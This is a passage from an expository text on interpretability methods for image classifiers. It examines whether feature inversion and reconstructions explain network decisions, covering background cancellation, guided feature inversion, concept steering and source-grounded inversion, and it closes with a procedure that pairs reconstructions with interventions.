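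The average ratio for the two groups was 0.906 for background changes and 1.089 for foreground changes. Contributions from the background therefore tended to cancel, while those from the foreground tended to reinforce each other. The cancellation was mild on average, and only 266 of the 444 photographs had a background ratio below 1. However, when Shu assigned the same channels to two groups at random, the average ratio was higher by 0.792, so grouping them by the sign of their weights clearly matters.

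The result changes when each channel counts separately. The average background ratio for all 512 channels was 9.263, and 248 of the 444 photographs had a ratio above 1 for the separate channels but below 1 for the two groups. This can happen when the channels within each group reinforce one another but the two groups partly cancel. For example, if ten channels contribute 1 each and another ten contribute −0.2 each, the total is 8 and the ratio for the 20 channels is 64/10.4, or about 6.2. The two groups contribute 10 and −2, so their ratio is 64/104, or about 0.6.

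The pet classifier therefore did not ignore the background. A low ratio does not imply a small effect. In the example with 20 channels, cancellation reduces a contribution of 10 to a total of 8, which is still large. When Shu blurred the photographs heavily, the two-group ratio for the background fell from 0.906 to 0.619, but the classifier responded more strongly overall to background changes, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%.

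Cancellation is also not a general property of image networks. In four classifiers, Shu estimated a change from background edits, added it to a hidden layer, and divided its effect between four routes through the remaining layers. He compared this with random changes of the same size.

| Network | Ratio for background changes | Ratio for random changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.158 | 1.133 |
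| ResNet-50 | 1.754 | 1.377 |
| Swin-T | 1.113 | 0.992 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Only the plain vision transformer, ViT-B/16, showed strong cancellation, and it cancelled random changes about as much as changes related to the background. This suggests that the cancellation comes from how its routes combine in general rather than from a mechanism that specifically suppresses backgrounds.

### One group of units with opposite effects

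If a group of units opposes the effect of a background change, weakening the group should make the effect larger. For example, if the contributions are 3 and −2, weakening the second by 10% raises the total from 1 to 1.2. Shu tested this on ViT-B/16 using two class margins, where a margin is the difference between the logits of two bird classes. One margin compared the American coot with the brambling, and the other the black swan with the ruffed grouse.

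For each margin, he selected a group of 384 units from the 3,072 in one part of the network, using a separate set of photographs. On 264 new photographs, he reduced each group's response to the background change by 10% and left its response to the original photograph unchanged. He read both margins from the same run of the network. The table gives the average change in the size of the background effect, in logits.

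| Weakened group | Coot and brambling margin | Swan and grouse margin |
|---|---|---|
| Group chosen for coot and brambling | +0.00019 | −0.00011 |
| Group chosen for swan and grouse | −0.00008 | +0.00041 |

Shu had chosen each group of units for one margin. Weakening either group increased the background's effect on that margin and reduced its effect on the other. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Whether a group strengthens or opposes the background's effect therefore depends on which classes one compares. As with the duck networks, a reconstruction could not show this difference.

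The largest change, 0.00041 logits, alters the odds between the two classes by only about 0.04%. Small changes are expected because Shu weakened the groups by only a tenth, but the test does not show that these units ever decide a label. Each margin also compares two fixed classes, whatever bird is in the photograph, and the network may predict a class that is neither of them.

The pattern also holds only on average. When Shu weakened the coot and brambling group, the first margin rose and the second fell for only 97 of the 264 photographs. When he weakened the other group, the opposite happened for 115. He found a larger average effect in a vision transformer trained further on bird photographs. Ignoring their signs, the four changes in the table add up to about 0.0008 logits, compared with 0.0035 for that network.

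### A wing patch that the reconstruction loses

A reconstruction can also leave out information that is present in the features. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) studied this in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, where they argue that one can decide what a compressed image may leave out only after specifying the tasks it must support. Their example uses two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. A chestnut wing patch helps to tell them apart, but it became harder to see in reconstructions from the later blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

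Furutanpey and Bunte trained a decoder for each of the network's last four blocks to minimise squared pixel error on ImageNet photographs. They then trained classifiers, which they call readers, to recognise 200 bird species. For each block, they trained two readers on the features and two on the images reconstructed from those features. They compared the readers on 30 photographs each of the bunting and the grosbeak, allowing only those two answers.

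| Block | Correct from features, out of 60 | Correct from reconstructions, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58 and 58 | 55 and 53 |
| 14 | 57 and 58 | 52 and 51 |
| 15 | 56 and 56 | 53 and 52 |
| 16 | 56 and 56 | 50 and 49 |

At block 16, the last one, average accuracy was 93.3% from the features and 82.5% from the reconstructions. The decoder works from the features alone, so it seems to have lost some of their information about the species.

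The decoder probably lost the wing patch because it was trained to minimise squared pixel error. A small patch covers few pixels, so getting its colour wrong adds little to the total error, even if the patch is the best clue to the species. The decoder also learned from general ImageNet photographs, not from close-ups of birds. A decoder trained to preserve differences between species might have kept the patch visible.

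However, the sample is small, and the gap at block 16 amounts to six or seven photographs out of 60. The measured difference is 10.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 if the two sets of answers were independent. The feature readers did better than the image readers at every block, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but every comparison used the same 60 photographs. Some of the gap could also come from differences in architecture between the two kinds of reader.

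These accuracies also don't describe the ResNet-50's own decisions. Furutanpey and Bunte gave each reader a new output layer for the 200 species, and for the features of the last three blocks they also retrained a copy of the network's final block. The original remaining layers were left unchanged and produced the same ImageNet classifications from the features as before. The experiment shows that the features contained information about the species that the reconstructions partly lost, but it doesn't show whether the original network used the wing patch. One could test that by recolouring the patch in the photographs and checking whether the network's logits change.

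The apple and the pet photographs show that seeing a detail in a reconstruction is weak evidence that it affected the decision. A decoder can recover colour from scores that do not determine the label, and background information can remain in many channels while its effects partly cancel. Details that are missing or barely readable may still matter, as the counting network and the two birds show. A probe may read little from a token that changes the answer, and a decoder may blur a detail that another reader can still use. A better decoder might restore the chestnut patch, but it would also show more of the information that has little or no effect on the decision.

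## Can inversion be combined with other methods to account for a decision?

Feature inversion uses only the part of the network below the chosen layer, so explaining a decision requires another source of information about the readout, g. Researchers have added a class score to the inversion objective, run reconstructions back through the network, altered the features before inverting them, and paired each picture with a separate intervention. These combinations vary widely in how much they reveal about g.

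### Guided feature inversion

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, used inversion to find the parts of a photograph that led a classifier to its prediction. Subtracting an ordinary reconstruction from the photograph gave a very noisy map. They therefore allowed only mixtures of the photograph x₀ and a background image b:

$$\tilde{x}(m) = m \odot x_0 + (1 - m) \odot b$$

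The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The photograph shows where the mask is 1, and the background shows where it is 0. The background can be white noise, a uniform image in ImageNet's average colour, or a blurred copy of the photograph, which Du and colleagues used in their experiments. They then look for the mask that minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(\tilde{x}(m)) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

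where d is the number of mask values. The first term is the usual mismatch between features. A mask of 1 everywhere would make it zero, so the second term penalises the average value of the mask. The best mask therefore keeps a small part of the photograph that nearly reproduces the features.

A mask that can vary freely at every pixel tends to break up into scattered specks. To prevent this, Du and colleagues build the mask from the classifier's own activations. In VGG-19, they take a weighted sum of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, rescale it to the range 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. This leaves only 512 non-negative weights to find, and a penalty on their size replaces the penalty on the mask.

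Up to this point the method has not used g. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the mask covers both animals. A second stage then adjusts the same weights ω to minimise

$$-\,p_c(\tilde{x}(m)) + \lambda\, p_c(\tilde{x}(1-m)) + \delta \lVert \omega \rVert_1$$

where p_c is the probability of class c. This favours a mask that keeps what the network needs to recognise class c and leaves a remainder that the network no longer assigns to c. Both probabilities come from the whole network, so the readout now influences the mask. In the example, the mask for "African elephant" covers only the elephant, and the mask for "zebra" only the zebra.

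To measure how well the masks locate objects, Du and colleagues drew a box around the brightest part of each mask and compared it with a box people had drawn around the object. They counted an error when the overlap was half or less of the total area the two boxes covered. On ImageNet's validation photographs, the error was 38.2%, compared with 41.7% for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and 42.0% for guided backpropagation. A separate network trained to produce masks did slightly better, at 36.9%. In another test, on photographs that often contained several objects, the highest point of the mask fell on an object of the right class 54.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's channels by the gradients of the class score, and 48.3% for always choosing the centre of the picture.

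These tests measure how well a mask matches boxes drawn by people, not whether it shows what the network relied on. In the earlier example of the duck on a pond, network B bases its score entirely on the water, so a correct mask for B would cover the water, and the localisation test would count it as an error. The localisation error also depends on the layer used to build the mask. When Du and colleagues used an earlier pooling layer of VGG-19, the error rose from 38.2% to 54.0%, although the classifier and its decisions were the same.

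A mask for a class also doesn't show why the network did or didn't predict that class. VGG-19 gave "zebra" a probability of only 0.2% for the photograph of the two animals, and the method still located the zebra. Du and colleagues also altered a photograph of a trailer truck slightly so that the network classified it as "container ship" instead. The mask for "trailer truck" still covered the truck. They consider this a sign of robustness, but it doesn't explain why the network's classification changed to "container ship".

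The result is closer to attribution than to a full account, because it assigns each pixel a degree of relevance to one class, which plain inversion does not do. It could distinguish network A, which relies on the duck's shape, from network B. But it would probably give the same mask for networks A and D, which both rely on shape, although only A still recognises the duck when a reed hides part of it. The mask shows where the relevant information is but not which property of that region mattered, such as its shape or its colour. Unlike the values from integrated gradients, the mask's values do not add up to a change in the score, because the method rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

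### What a round trip shows

Feeding a reconstruction back into the network involves g without changing the inversion method. If the network makes the same decision on the photograph and on the reconstruction, the reconstruction has kept enough information for that decision. It has usually kept much more, and the test does not show which part mattered. A reconstruction of the duck on the pond contains both the duck and the water, so networks A and B would both label it "duck".

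The test reveals less about g as the reconstruction improves. If the features match exactly, the decision must be the same, so the test only checks the inversion. A changed decision is more informative because it shows that g responds to some difference between the two sets of features. But thousands of values may have changed at once, and the test doesn't identify which ones changed the decision. The cause could also be something the image prior added rather than something the inversion lost.

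A reconstruction that passes the test also may not look like the photograph. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu ran a 2,000-step optimisation search on 16 photographs and a ResNet-18. The features of the resulting images had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target features, but the pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 with the original pixels. Shu's own method matched pixels better than features. In a larger test on a ResNet-18, its pixel similarity was 0.938 and its feature similarity 0.652. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, the figures were 0.70 and 0.25.

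Round-trip tests would be stricter if they compared logits instead of only labels, because the predicted class can stay the same while its lead over the next class nearly disappears. It would also help to compare the result with pictures generated from the class name alone. In the tests of FeatInv, such pictures from MiniSD passed about 70% of the time. Neither change would show which part of the photograph mattered, because that requires at least two images that differ in that part.

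### Changing a concept before inverting

Neukirch and colleagues propose using FeatInv to make such a comparison, by showing in pictures what happens when one steers a concept. The researcher strengthens or weakens a concept in the feature map, generates an image from the altered features, and compares it with an image generated from the original ones. If the concept is a direction v in feature space and s is the size of the change, the altered features are

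$$\varphi' = \varphi + s\,v$$

The two images help show what the direction v represents. For instance, weakening a direction that a researcher has labelled "water" might also remove the reeds, which would suggest that the label is too narrow. But the diffusion model produces both images from the features alone, so the size of the visible difference does not reliably show how much the change in features affects the decision.

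The output therefore has to be measured as well. The most direct way is to put the altered features into the readout and calculate

$$g(\varphi') - g(\varphi)$$

This calculation takes little compute for the classifiers that Neukirch and colleagues studied, because little more than an average over positions and a weighted sum follows the feature map they used. Repeating it with changes of the same size in random directions would show whether the network is especially sensitive to this concept or responds similarly to any change of that size.

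The generated images should also be run back through the whole network. If the image made from φ′ has features close to φ′ and produces similar logits, it represents the change fairly. If not, the diffusion model has probably altered something else. For example, when given features with less water, the model may add grass around the duck, which would make the scene look natural but could itself affect the score. Both images should start from the same random noise; otherwise, some of the differences between them may come from the noise.

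In the duck example, setting the background feature to 0 would give the same picture for networks A and B, a duck without water, but only B's score would fall. In network C, setting only the first of the two background channels to 0 also lowers the score, but no photograph produces such features, because the two channels always change together. FeatInv would still return a natural-looking picture, but whether or not it showed water, it would not correspond to the features that gave the lower score. Measuring the output would still be a valid test of g, but the picture would not illustrate that test.

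### Tracing selected features back through one photograph

Shu combines inversion and intervention more systematically. His "source-grounded" inversion method uses a single backward pass instead of a search. Ordinary backpropagation calculates how sensitive the output is to each value but does not recover the values themselves, so Shu corrects its signal at each stage of the network.

He prepares the corrections in advance, usually with 4,096 photographs. For each stage, he records the activations and the signal that backpropagation delivers from the stage above. He then fits a matrix G that estimates the activations from the signal, using a form of least squares that has an exact solution. To invert features of a new photograph, he first runs it through the network and sets every channel to zero except the selected ones. Let u be the values at the current stage, C the number of channels,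 and J the derivatives of this stage with respect to the one below. The first estimate for the stage below is

$$y_0 = G\,J^{\top} \frac{u}{C}$$

He then checks this estimate by multiplying it by J, which carries it forward again, and comparing the result with u. A second matrix D, fitted in the same way as G, turns the difference into a correction:

$$y = y_0 + D\,J^{\top}(u - J\,y_0)$$

The corrected estimate y becomes the new u, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. On a ResNet-18, the pixel similarity to the photograph was almost zero for plain backpropagation, 0.901 with G alone and 0.938 with both corrections. The second correction mattered much more on ViT-B/32, where it raised the similarity from 0.312 to 0.702.

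The image depends on the selected features, since setting them all to zero always gives a blank image, but the derivatives can matter more. When Shu combined the features of one photograph with the derivatives of another in the ResNet-18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 with the photograph that supplied the derivatives and 0.034 with the one that supplied the features. In ViT-B/32, the features mattered more, with a similarity of about 0.25 for the photograph that supplied them and 0.10 for the other.

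This procedure still doesn't use the readout. Shu brings it in when he chooses which channels to invert. He takes the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up, and gives each channel k of the chosen layer a score:

$$s_k = \left\langle h_k,\; \frac{\partial (z_{\text{predicted}} - z_{\text{runner-up}})}{\partial h_k} \right\rangle$$

Here h_k holds the channel's activations, and the brackets mean the sum of each activation times its derivative. A channel with a large positive score seems to support the predicted class. Shu inverts the group of channels with the highest scores to get a picture. Separately, he replaces the same group's activations with their average over the calibration photographs, runs the rest of the network, and measures how far the margin falls. He never feeds the picture back into the network in this test.

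He did this for three classifiers trained on bird species, at four depths and with groups of 1, 4, 8 and 16 channels, for a total of 48 settings. He tested each classifier on 16 photographs that it had labelled correctly. In all 48 settings, replacing the highest-scoring group lowered the margin more than replacing matched random groups did, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Setting the channels to zero instead of their average gave the same result. Replacing the channels with the most negative scores had the opposite effect at the last layer of all three networks. Replacing the top 16 channels also often changed the predicted class. For the ResNet-18, this happened in 31% to 81% of photographs, depending on the layer.

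The interventions are good evidence that these groups of channels affect the decision, at least in the photographs tested, but not that the pictures show why. Shu chose the channels by their activations and derivatives before he inverted anything, so the 48 results would be the same without the pictures. The results for the last layer of a ResNet-18 are also unsurprising, because only an average and a weighted sum remain after it. If a channel there contributes 2 to the margin, setting it to zero lowers the margin by exactly 2. The results from earlier layers are more informative, since the network could have compensated for the missing channels.

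The same method also produces pictures of features that have no effect on the decision. Shu inverted each of the 49 patch tokens of ViT-B/32 separately for 128 photographs. At layer 2, about 42% of the resulting picture, measured by its total strength, lay in the token's own patch. By layer 14, the last, this share fell to 6.5%, and the rest was spread over the image. But the final patch tokens cannot affect the decision, and setting any of them to zero changed nothing. Someone with only the pictures might conclude that each of these tokens contributed evidence from the whole image.

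### When the derivatives supply the picture

In his later study, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu uses inversion only to suggest hypotheses. He accepts a claim about what the network does only if direct measurements inside the network and interventions on new inputs support it.

He gives a simple example of how a method that uses derivatives can go wrong. Suppose a layer computes only the length of its input, h(x) = ‖x‖. For x = (3, 4), the length is

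$$h(x) = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

The inputs (5, 0) and (0, −5) also have length 5, so the value 5 contains no information about direction. The derivative of the length, however, is x divided by its length, which is (0.6, 0.8). Carrying the value 5 back through this derivative gives

$$5 \times (0.6,\; 0.8) = (3,\; 4)$$

This is exactly the original input. The same calculation recovers every other input except zero, where the length has no derivative. A picture made this way would seem to show exactly what the layer held, although the direction came entirely from the derivative. If a readout then output "yes" whenever h was above 4, the direction could not affect the output. A trained decoder would avoid this error because it would receive only the number 5, which is the same for (3, 4) and (5, 0).

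Shu also tested whether inversion could show the readout's effect if it included the readout's sensitivities. He calculated how a class margin responds to each value in a hidden layer of a ResNet-18 pet classifier, then carried these sensitivities back to the pixels, once by ordinary backpropagation and once by his inversion method. In both cases he adjusted for how the values vary together across photographs. He proves that the two methods give the same answer for a chain of fixed linear layers when the estimates are exact. The proof does not apply to a real network, because its derivatives change from photograph to photograph.

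On 444 photographs, Shu used each version to rank eight small changes to the pixels by their effect on the margin. The average rank correlation was 0.9936 for backpropagation and 0.0139 for inversion (confidence interval −0.027 to 0.056), so inversion was no better than guessing. The difference between the two versions was about as large as the backpropagated version itself, as it would be if inversion had returned a blank image.

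The pictures from Shu's earlier inversion method, which had suggested that background contributions cancel, have similar limits. They correlated only weakly with the cancellation he measured in individual photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.088 for the background and a confidence interval that included zero. The pictures also depended on how he weighted the channels. Weighting them by the derivatives alone, rather than by the derivatives multiplied by the activations, raised the foreground's share of the picture's energy from 57% to 66% for the same network.

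Inversion can help a researcher decide which channels to test first. Shu inverted single channels for 1,020 bird photographs, removed what their pictures had in common, and used the remainder to choose channels that seemed sensitive to a particular region. Those channels did slightly better than random channels of similar strength on all four of his direct measurements, including one of their effect on a class margin, but it remained unclear whether removing the common part had improved the selection. The effects he predicted from the pictures had an average correlation of only 0.0485 with the measured ones. A researcher who relied on the pictures to predict an effect would usually be wrong about its size and often about its direction.

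### Pairing a reconstruction with an intervention

Suppose a network labels a photograph "duck", and a reconstruction from one of its layers shows a duck on a pond. The following procedure tests whether the water contributed to the decision, and each step supports a different conclusion.

1. Record the margin between "duck" and the runner-up for the original photograph. The margin can reveal effects that are too small to change the label.

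2. Invert every value that the later layers receive, using several image priors or several samples. At least one method should work from the features alone, without derivatives taken at the photograph. If the water appears each time, the layer probably holds information about it, or about something that usually occurs with it. That makes the water worth testing, but says nothing yet about the decision.

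3. Run the reconstruction through the network and compare its features and margin with those of the photograph. A close match means that the picture is a reasonable substitute for the photograph at this layer. It does not show that the water mattered.

4. Remove the water from the original photograph without changing the duck, and fill the gap in several different ways. If the margin changes similarly each time, the decision on this photograph depends on the water. If it changes only when the gap is filled with grass, the grass may be responsible. If the layer's features stay exactly the same, the water cannot affect the decision through this layer.

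5. Copy the activations from the edited photograph into a run on the original, first for the whole layer and then for groups of channels, separately and together. Copying the whole layer should reproduce the margin of the edited photograph, and if it doesn't, part of the effect bypasses the layer. A group that changes the margin more than random groups of similar size and strength carries some of the effect. In network C, copying either background channel alone would change the score, but copying the whole layer would not. Both channels therefore affect the score, but removing the water does not.

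6. Use these results to predict the margins for new photographs and new edits before running the network on them. The photographs used to choose the channels should not be used again here. Accurate predictions support a claim about how the network recognises ducks in general, and the size of the errors shows how complete the explanation is. An explanation that predicts the effect of removing the water but fails when a reed covers the duck's head accounts for only part of the decision.
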